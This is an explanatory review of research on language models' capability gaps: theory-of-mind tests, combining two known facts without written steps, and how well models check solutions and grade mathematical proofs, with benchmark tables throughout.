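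More reasoning effort can also replace one bias with another. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints scores for a version of the Sally test that includes characters who know the truth. When o3-mini's effort setting was raised from low to high, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true beliefs. The average was 64% at both settings. At high effort, the model seems more likely to treat characters as ignorant, which would raise its score on SimpleToM.

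That habit doesn't explain o1-preview's lead, though. That model scored 100% on false beliefs and 36% on true ones, but o1 had a similar imbalance at low effort and still did badly on SimpleToM.

Results for V3 and R1 on other tests are also mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, without separating awareness from behaviour. R1 scored higher than V3 on a broad set of social questions (80.1% against 76.3%), but lower on conversations (74.9% against 78.2%). It also scored lower on HiToM (54.9% against 69.4%), which has nested questions such as where Ann thinks Bob thinks an object is. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% on HiToM as its reasoning effort was raised from the lowest setting to the highest.

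Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms social understanding, but their output limit may explain some of the apparent harm. They limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. R1's errors on HiToM cluster around that length, so some of them may be answers that were cut off. Qwen3-8B also improved when the researchers stopped its thinking early and made it answer, which is what we would expect if it had been reaching the limit. The results are therefore weak evidence that thinking itself does harm, though they provide no evidence that reasoning training reliably helps.

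### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help on three models without built-in reasoning. The simplest was to tell the model to think step by step. In another, they put the awareness question back into the prompt together with the answer the model itself had given, and then asked about behaviour or judgment. A third told the model to think step by step and to consider what each person is or isn't aware of. These are the results in per cent, with behaviour first and judgment second:

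| Help | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Think step by step about who knows what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and thinking about who knows what | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

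With general advice to think, every model still scored below 50% on judgment. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score from 67.0% to 96.9%, within a point of its awareness score. The reminder added no new information about the story, since Claude had already identified the character as unaware.

The reminder helps little when the answer it repeats is wrong. GPT-3.5 was usually wrong about awareness, and its behaviour score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reminder improved the behaviour score by 21 points but cut the judgment score from 54.6% to 27.2%.

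All three models came close to full marks in the last row of the table, which shows that the questions are answerable. These scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because asking a model to consider who is unaware is a strong hint in a benchmark where everyone is unaware. Gu and colleagues could have checked for this by adding stories in which Mary had already seen the mould.

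### Missing ability or unused ability?

The gap could exist because the model can't predict what someone will do from what they believe, or because it can but does so only when something in the prompt triggers it. Developers would need better training in the first case, but better prompts might be enough in the second.

Claude's results favour the view that, at least when predicting behaviour, it has the ability to reason about beliefs but fails to use it. When it can see its own answer about what Mary knows, it almost always draws the right conclusion about what she will do. A fair objection is that a competent reader considers what Mary knows without being told to, and Claude doesn't. But that means Claude lacks only the ability to notice when beliefs matter, which is a much smaller deficiency than being unable to reason about them.

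*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tested the two explanations on three small models. Besides the reminder, the researchers tried putting one solved behaviour question, about a similar situation, into the prompt. They also tried test-time training. Before each question, the model took three small training steps on that same solved example, adjusting only a few added parameters. The researchers then reset those parameters before the next question. Again, the table gives behaviour first and judgment second, in per cent:

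| Help | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 / 74.0 | 28.9 / 26.2 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Reminder | 62.0 / 85.4 | 63.2 / 34.0 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Solved example in the prompt | 60.5 / 45.4 | 66.0 / 14.0 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Test-time training | 55.0 / 74.5 | 37.1 / 26.4 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 66.4 / 86.4 | 69.7 / 33.7 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

The reminder alone raised Llama's behaviour score by 34 points, and the reminder and training together raised it by 41. The reminder does not change the model's parameters, so Llama must already have had much of the ability.

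The solved example raised Llama's behaviour score by 37 points but cut its judgment score almost in half, and Qwen's judgment score fell by 29 points. If the example had taught these models to think about what people know, their judgment scores should have improved too. It may just have shown them which kind of action to pick, since the right action is always what someone who suspects nothing would do.

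The evidence that models have an ability they aren't using is much weaker for judgment. GPT-OSS-20B began at 3.1%, and its best result, with a solved example from a different kind of situation, was 42.2%, still worse than guessing. Correct information also helped only a little on DynToM, a test of how people's beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. With a correct table of everyone's mental states, Qwen's score rose from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0% and GPT-OSS's from 13.0% to 14.5%. Guessing would give about 14%. The models had been given the beliefs and still mostly failed to reason about how they changed, which looks more like a missing ability.

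For models this small, the measured gap depends heavily on the scoring method. Gu and colleagues had models write their answers, while the follow-up compared the probabilities a model gave to the two options. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is 42 points by the first method and 72 by the second, while for Qwen 2.5 7B it is 52 and 21. Both methods used the same stories, so neither method's figure should be taken as the size of the gap in these models. The second method also doesn't allow a written chain of thought, so the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B had to answer without one.

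This evidence is inconclusive for frontier models, which are far larger. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) offers another hint from a simple game in which a character can take what is in a nearby box or cross the room to a basket. GPT-4o's predictions fitted a human-like model of beliefs, desires and costs better than the alternatives, but the game wasn't very demanding because the right answer was the box 85% of the time.

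### Familiar tests with a twist

De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its thinking mode on and off. Claude got everything right on the ordinary Sally test in both modes. The researchers then wrote 14 questions with small changes that alter the answer, and Claude averaged 71% on these with thinking and 50% without.

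In one of these, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Answering without reasoning first, Claude said Jake would believe the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys himself. This fits well with the idea that Claude had the ability to solve the problem but didn't use it the first time.

Claude has had its reasoning training in both modes, so comparing them doesn't show what the training added. The comparison also uses only 14 questions. The researchers recommend comparing reasoning models with their base models.

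Thinking also failed completely on some of the changes. Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back he can see the flower, so he has no reason to go to the chest. Claude reasoned that this was a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. No model got full marks on any of the four questions about objects in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suspect that models need a mental picture of the room. I think there is a simpler explanation, that the story looks like a famous puzzle and the models give that puzzle's answer.

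### Newer models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, appears to be the newest model with published SimpleToM scores. Two other studies from 2026 show how it handles beliefs in different tasks.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move it. For each of the 600 tasks, the researchers also wrote a story in which someone had already achieved the goal, and asked the model what each character believed.

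Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false beliefs were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. At that rate, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would pass only about 54% of the versions that required action. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, and it was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The study used a very strict threshold for a difference, so it could have missed a modest gap. Even so, any gap in GPT-5 was too small to detect, while the gap was plain in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model of about the same age.

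GPT-5 is less good at predicting how real people respond. In a study from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice puts her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. People put the chance that Alice would look in the blue container first at 59% to 71%, depending on the version of the story. GPT-5 predicted they would say 80% to 85%, at every level of reasoning effort. Roughly half of its chains of thought cited research findings, such as that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container, but the people in this study were less certain than those findings suggest.

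## Knowing two facts and combining them

Someone who knows that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and that Boyne was born in 1971, can work out when the book's author was born. A language model may know both facts and still get the year wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask three questions in separate prompts:

1. Who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*?
2. When was John Boyne born?
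3. When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?

Boyne is the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first question and the subject of the second. Despite its name, the compositionality gap is a conditional failure rate. It is the share of items where a model gets the third question wrong, among the items where it gets the first two right.

Suppose a model gets both facts right for 60 books out of 100, and gives the right year for 36 of those 60. It misses the other 24, so its compositionality gap is 24/60, or 40%. A larger model might get both facts right for 90 books and give the right year for 54 of them. It answers 50% more questions correctly, but its gap is still 36/90, or 40%, so it recalls more facts but is no better at combining them.

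### GPT-3 and Llama 2

Ofir Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. Larger models improved faster on questions about single facts than on questions that combined two facts, so the gap did not shrink with size.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the cause inside Meta's Llama 2 models. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete it, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. The researchers tested the two steps separately:

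- **First step.** They compared this prompt with one about a different song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether "Superstition" brought the model's internal state closer to the name Stevie Wonder.
- **Second step.** They pushed the internal state further towards Stevie Wonder, and checked whether the model's completion became more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each effect appeared at the model layer where it was most frequent. By chance, each effect would appear in 50% of cases.

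| Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| Second step | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models were better at working out whom the prompt was about, but no better at using that information. This could be why the gap in GPT-3 did not shrink. The measures are indirect, though. They are taken one layer at a time, use only the first piece of a name, and don't depend on whether the final answer was right. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. When Yang and colleagues identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second step worked more than 80% of the time at every model size.

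### Larger models and reasoning models

In October 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models and a wider range of tasks. Their 18 tasks include going from a film to its director's year of birth, from a landmark to the capital of its country, and from a number to twice its remainder after division by 20. Each prompt gives ten solved examples and a new input but no instruction, so the model also has to work out the task. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed 20% to 100% of the combined questions for which it could do each step separately.

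To compare models, they used four of the tasks, with 100 items each:

- find the opposite of a word and translate it into Spanish
- add 100 to a number and double the result
- go from a park to the capital of its country
- go from a book to its author's year of birth

These were the compositionality gaps over the four tasks together:

| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
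| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrank with size in both families, unlike in GPT-3, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, though the larger model had also been instruction-tuned, so that comparison doesn't isolate size. The tasks and prompts also differ from those of 2022, so we can't tell whether size helps newer models more or whether it helps more on these tasks.

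The two reasoning models, R1 and o4-mini, could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, while V3 and GPT-4o answered immediately. Each comparison therefore mixes the effect of reasoning training with the effect of writing down the middle step. A run in which V3 also wrote out its steps would have separated the two effects.

A gap remains even when a model can write the steps down, although by definition it knows both facts. One likely reason is that the models sometimes misread the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with both size and reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. They did not try this with the OpenAI models, so some of o4-mini's 18% may also come from misreading. The token limit could also have hurt R1 if the model ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

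A newer model did much better on clearly worded questions. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of a set of two-, three- and four-step questions when it could reason first, and 99.7% of the single-step questions that made them up. For well-known facts, the gap between knowing facts and combining them has nearly closed in models that write out their steps.

### Answering without written steps

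The gap remains much wider when a model has to answer immediately. Researchers care about this case partly because a model that needs to write down its steps is easier to supervise, since people can read them.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it picks the right country without using any information about the Olympics. They therefore excluded questions whose starting item (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

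Khandelwal and Pavlick also saw signs that models sometimes skip the middle step. They translated the internal state of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 into words at each layer. The English opposite appeared first when the model went from a word to the Spanish for its opposite, but they found no trace of the director when it went from a film to its director's year of birth. The presence of such a trace was only weakly related to accuracy, so skipping the step can work well too, though presumably only for pairs that the model has learned to associate.

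The January 2026 test tried to rule out such associations by chaining facts that have little to do with each other. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. The test also had two other safeguards:

- Each kind of question had many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.
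- The questions avoided descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that a question about his birthday would be closer to one step than two.

These are some of the results without written reasoning, in per cent:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Every model was at or near chance on four steps. The improvement since GPT-4 is large but not steady. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on this test than the older Opus 4.

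These scores measure accuracy, so they fall both when a model doesn't know one of the facts and when it fails to combine them. The distinction hardly matters for Opus 4.5, because it knew nearly all the single facts. The test didn't check whether the other models knew them, so some of GPT-4's errors may come from facts it didn't know.

The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 also depend on filler text in the prompt, which counted from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the numbers, Gemini's score fell to 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions, and Opus 4's fell to 17% and 5%. The numbers contain no information, but they let the model do more computation before it answers, as the repeated "Let me think." did in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

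Gemini's score is less certain than the others because users cannot turn off its reasoning. The test supplied the start of Gemini's answer and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Gemini could still have done some hidden reasoning, but then it should have scored higher on four-step questions.

A related set of questions shows what makes combining facts hard. Some asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Others asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum.

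| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element whose number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

A model can look up two facts at the same time to add them, but it has to finish the sum before it can look up the element's name. The models could evidently handle several facts at once, but struggled when one lookup depended on the result of another.

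Some smaller models fail to combine two facts even when the prompt states both. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained base models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. He then gave them the birth years of three people and told them which of the three shared a birth year with each of three others. For example, if the prompt says that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Standard Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

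Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, answered two- and three-step questions perfectly without written reasoning when its prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the question. It has had far more training of every kind, so we can't tell from the comparison which part made the difference. Allen-Zhu suspects that developers introduce reasoning examples too late and recommends including simple two-step ones early in pretraining.

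### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to be a large step forward. In an informal test of 24 handwritten questions, each run at least 20 times, it did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every question. No reasoning tokens were reported for any answer.

One group of questions concerns an airport that bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how directly they identify the city that the airport serves:

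| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, but it reaches its limit several steps later than Sol. The percentages come from repeated attempts at a few questions and may not hold for others. Guessing is also easier here than in the January test, because surnames have few plausible lengths, so only a few elements could be the answer. Easier guessing can't explain Astra's lead, because Sol could have guessed just as well.

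### Two new facts, or one new and one old

To find out why models fail to combine facts, researchers need to control how the models learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models on the individual facts, each worded 30 ways, and on two-step questions and answers for 450 of the pairs. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs by asking where each person's spouse was born.

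All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts. They did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they couldn't. In the two models where the researchers could check the probabilities, the right city was hardly more likely than a random one, so there was no sign of partial success either.

As with the reversal curse, the results depended a lot on where the facts appeared. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could answer some of the questions when both facts were in its prompt or had always appeared in the same training document. In the second case, it may just have learned to associate Russ with Showing.

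Llama also succeeded when only one of the two facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught it facts such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on it already knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. Without writing out any steps, Llama then correctly answered about 20% of questions that required both facts, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. It knew the older fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both.

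The researchers first suspected that the model stored the facts in the wrong order. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer can use only the output of the layers below it. If the model stores Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay only after the text has passed the layer that holds the birthplace. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains should be in the right order, and the models got almost none right. Forcing the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones did not help.

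Balesni and colleagues favor the explanation that the model uses the bridge entity in two different forms. From "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce Hay as an output. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to Hay as an input. The output form may not work as an input for the next lookup. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads "Hay" like any other word in its prompt. This explanation does not account for why the model can combine a new fact with an old one, a question they left open.

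### Facts a model has never used as a second step

An experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests an answer. The researchers trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 single facts about made-up symbols and on two-step examples built from 95% of these facts. The model saw the remaining 5% only on their own. The researchers then tested it on new combinations of both kinds of fact. The last column is for a looped model, explained below.

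| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | Succeeds | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Used in combinations | Succeeds after longer training | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Seen only alone | Fails | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Fails | 84% |

Whether the standard model eventually succeeds depends only on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the model's layers divide the work. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this for facts that have served as a second step in training, but for other facts they have learned only to pass on an answer. When the researchers further trained the upper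 layers to look up these other facts, the model became much better at combining them.

This would explain the difference that Balesni and colleagues found. People often write about Scala without naming it, so Llama had probably practised using facts about Scala as a second step. It had no such practice with the birthplace of the invented Hay. If so, combining an old first fact with a new second one should fail, but the 2024 experiments did not test this. The explanation is also consistent with the second step not improving with model size in Llama 2, since a larger model trained on the same text gets no additional practice.

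Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with ordinary English sentences. They invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers, friends and enemies. The training text contained plain biographies of everyone and, for some people, two-step statements such as when a person's friend was born. For people with only biographies, the basic model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-step ones. The researchers tried nine ways of writing the two-step statements about the other people, but none raised the two-step score for the biography-only group above 2%.

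The statements did help with the people they described, but only if some of them left out the friend's name. Accuracy stayed at 2% when every statement included the name, but without it reached 54% in English sentences and 71% in a compact data format. The best mixture reached 76%. Karmim and colleagues still suspect that the model had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1%.

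They conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if its pretraining data includes those people in combined contexts, and that more parameters cannot replace this exposure. Their evidence on size is limited because their largest model had only 774 million parameters. Two other results suggest the conclusion is too strong.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved the problem in a small model without any new combinations. They showed it every single fact a second time, with a placeholder in front, so that the fact stood where the second step of a two-step question would stand. The model could then combine even facts that it had never seen in a combination. This required three things:

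- **Combinations of other facts.** When the researchers removed every two-step example, the model did not learn to combine facts at all.
- **The same format for both groups.** Using the placeholder only for the facts that never appeared in combinations did not work.
- **Full coverage.** When only some of those facts had the placeholder, the model's success was only partial.

A model may therefore need to practice each fact in the second position and learn how to combine facts in general, but not see an example of every combination. This matters for real models because nobody could write down every pair of facts. It also makes Gemini 3 Pro's results less surprising. Gemini's training data probably contains no text linking Tesla's age at death to radon, but it does contain many texts that refer to an element indirectly. However, the experiment used only 200 made-up entities and no natural language.

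The other result comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose looped model passes its internal state through the same layers twice, so the second pass can use any lookup the first pass has learned. Looping fixed most of the failures without changing the training data. In tests with real facts from Wikidata, an online database, looped models still answered 62% to 79% of the questions whose second fact they had seen only on its own.

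GPT-6 Astra reportedly also has a looped design, which would be a natural explanation for its lead over Sol, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general ability. Only a comparison with a similar model without the loop could settle which explanation is right.

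## Checking solutions, proofs and finished work

Most of the gaps described so far are weaknesses that developers would like to remove. But when a model checks solutions better than it produces them, developers can use the gap to train it. They have the model write many answers, keep the ones it judges to be right, and train it on those, without an answer key or a stronger model as a teacher.

### How much a model gains from its own judgement

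Song and colleagues measured the benefit by having each model write 128 answers to every question and judge each answer once. They call the improvement from filtering the "generation-verification gap". "Self-filtering gain" describes it better, because it is a gain in accuracy on one task rather than a difference between two tasks. The relative gain is this gain divided by the largest gain possible.

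Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right four times. It then accepts three of the four right answers and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five answers it keeps are right, so filtering raises accuracy by 20 points, from 40% to 60%. The relative gain is 20/60, or 33%.

The gain depends on how much more readily the model accepts right answers than wrong ones:

odds that a kept answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

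In the example, the odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 6. The model accepts 75% of the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.25, so the odds rise to 9 to 6 among the answers it accepts. If a model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the odds don't change, however strict or lenient it is.

Song and colleagues tried several ways of checking on base models, mainly with mathematics problems. In the simplest, they used the probability that the model would label an answer "Correct". In others, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. They report that the smallest models gained nothing with nearly all of these methods. Their figures for the Qwen-2 family, which use the cut-offs that worked best, are slightly kinder to the smallest model. These are the gains in percentage points:

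| Qwen-2 | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoning, then a verdict | Reasoning, then a mark | Answer must pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 7 billion | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 72 billion | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The gain from removing wrong answers does not rise steadily with model size, because larger models make fewer errors and those errors are harder to spot. When the model reasons before scoring an answer, the relative gain seems to grow in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining computation, so each tenfold increase would add about the same amount. That amount differs between model families, and Song and colleagues present the relationship as a conjecture.

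They also used one model to check another's answers. A stronger verifier increased the gain, and a stronger generator reduced it. When a single model does both jobs, scaling it therefore has opposing effects on the gain.

Filtering did almost nothing for trivia. On 3,610 factual questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, although the largest answered only 41% correctly. When a model writes an answer to such a question, it has probably already used whatever it knows, so a second look adds little. (It may still recognise a true basketball score that someone else supplies.)

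Checking a full Sudoku grid takes far less work than solving a large puzzle, which should make Sudoku an ideal case. But on four-by-four puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing, while the 72-billion model went from 8.8% to 25.8%. Checking still takes some reasoning, which the smaller models apparently could not do.

### What happens when the gap closes

A developer can repeat the process by training the model on the answers it kept and then having it write and judge new ones. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every size. When the verifier used only the probability of "Correct", the gain ran out after one round.

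The answers also became less varied. After training, a model was more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many. Song and colleagues suggest that the verifier had rejected rare correct answers, so the model stopped writing them.

When a model has learned to write only answers it would accept, it also accepts its remaining mistakes. The ratio in the formula is then 1, and filtering removes nothing. Closing the gap would therefore end the gains from self-filtering even if the model still made many mistakes, and further progress would require a better verifier or new information. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained a model to agree with itself on trivia, its consistency rose far more than its accuracy.

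### Writing proofs and grading them

A proof is harder to judge than a calculation because a model can reach a true conclusion through false steps. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write and grade proofs in university mathematics. Models wrote proofs for 245 problems and graded 888 proofs by other models, which mathematicians with doctoral-level training had already marked. A model got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also gave a sound reason.

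Thirty-one problems from doctoral exams appear in both parts, which gives 31 writing tasks and 91 grading tasks on the same mathematics. These are the results for seven of the eleven entries, in per cent:

| Model | Proofs written correctly | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Overall grading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 62 | 53 | 64 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 96 | 47 | 63 |
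| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 68 | 63 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 99 | 41 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36 | 82 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 30 | 92 | 44 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 96 | 32 | 49 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two grading columns, which lowers the score of a grader that does well on only one kind of proof. Kong and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' writing and grading scores (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). Writing was only weakly related to the overall grading score (0.214). Models that ranked higher on writing tended to reject flawed proofs more often (0.784) but to accept valid proofs less often (−0.492).

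With only eleven entries, two of them the same model at different effort settings, the correlations of 0.214 and −0.492 could easily be due to chance. The 0.784 probably isn't, but it doesn't necessarily mean that better provers are better at finding mistakes, because a grader can reject more flawed proofs by rejecting more proofs of every kind. Averaging the two grading columns puts GPT-5.5 at 58%, below the 64% for GPT-OSS-120B, which could write almost none of the proofs. Judging from the percentages, only about 23 of the 91 proofs were valid, so the acceptance rates are imprecise.

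GPT-5.5 was also too strict on the larger set of 888 proofs. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated customary omissions or harmless choices of notation as real errors. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs. Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones.

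Avoiding a kind of error and noticing it in someone else's proof appear to be partly separate skills. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps, yet as a grader it missed such errors in 25 proofs. The comparison somewhat understates its grading ability, because the researchers selected plausible proofs on which another verifier gave conflicting verdicts, and models should make fewer grading mistakes on ordinary proofs.

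More reasoning effort improved GPT-5.5's proof writing much more than its grading. Raising the effort from high to the highest setting increased its score for writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3% to 64.5%. Its overall grading score stayed at 76.0% when only the verdict counted, and rose from 63.6% to 64.9% when the reasons counted too.

### Lenient graders

Other models grade too generously. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues collected proofs from five models for 272 problems at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight mathematicians and computer scientists spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Of the seven models that graded the same proofs, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 72.2%.

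DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was close to the experts', but the two often disagreed about which proofs should pass. Out of 1,000 such proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly reject 83 of the 677 and wrongly accept 128 of the 323, so it would pass 722 in total. The two kinds of error mostly cancel in the pass rate, which makes it a poor test of a grader.

GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. Llama and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, which suggests that a proof's appearance had some influence on their grades.

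A model's leniency also depends on the subject. Several models gave combinatorics proofs higher marks than the experts did, by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, some gave marks about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because they required details of routine steps that a specialist would leave out. A user therefore can't correct a model's marks by subtracting the same amount in every subject.

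Favouritism towards related models does not explain the leniency. After allowing for a proof's quality and the grader's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that models scored proofs from their own family at most 0.033 higher. In the test with medical images, however, models accepted their own wrong answers much more readily, so favouritism may depend on the task.

### Whether grading needs a frontier model

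If checking is easier than proving, a small model might be able to check what only a large one can prove. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. The models graded proofs of olympiad-level problems, and the researchers averaged each model's accuracy on valid proofs with its accuracy on flawed ones.

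Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. Naik and colleagues call this gap small given the difference in scale, but guessing scores 50%, and the weakest model was wrong nearly twice as often as the strongest (23.4% against 12.3%).

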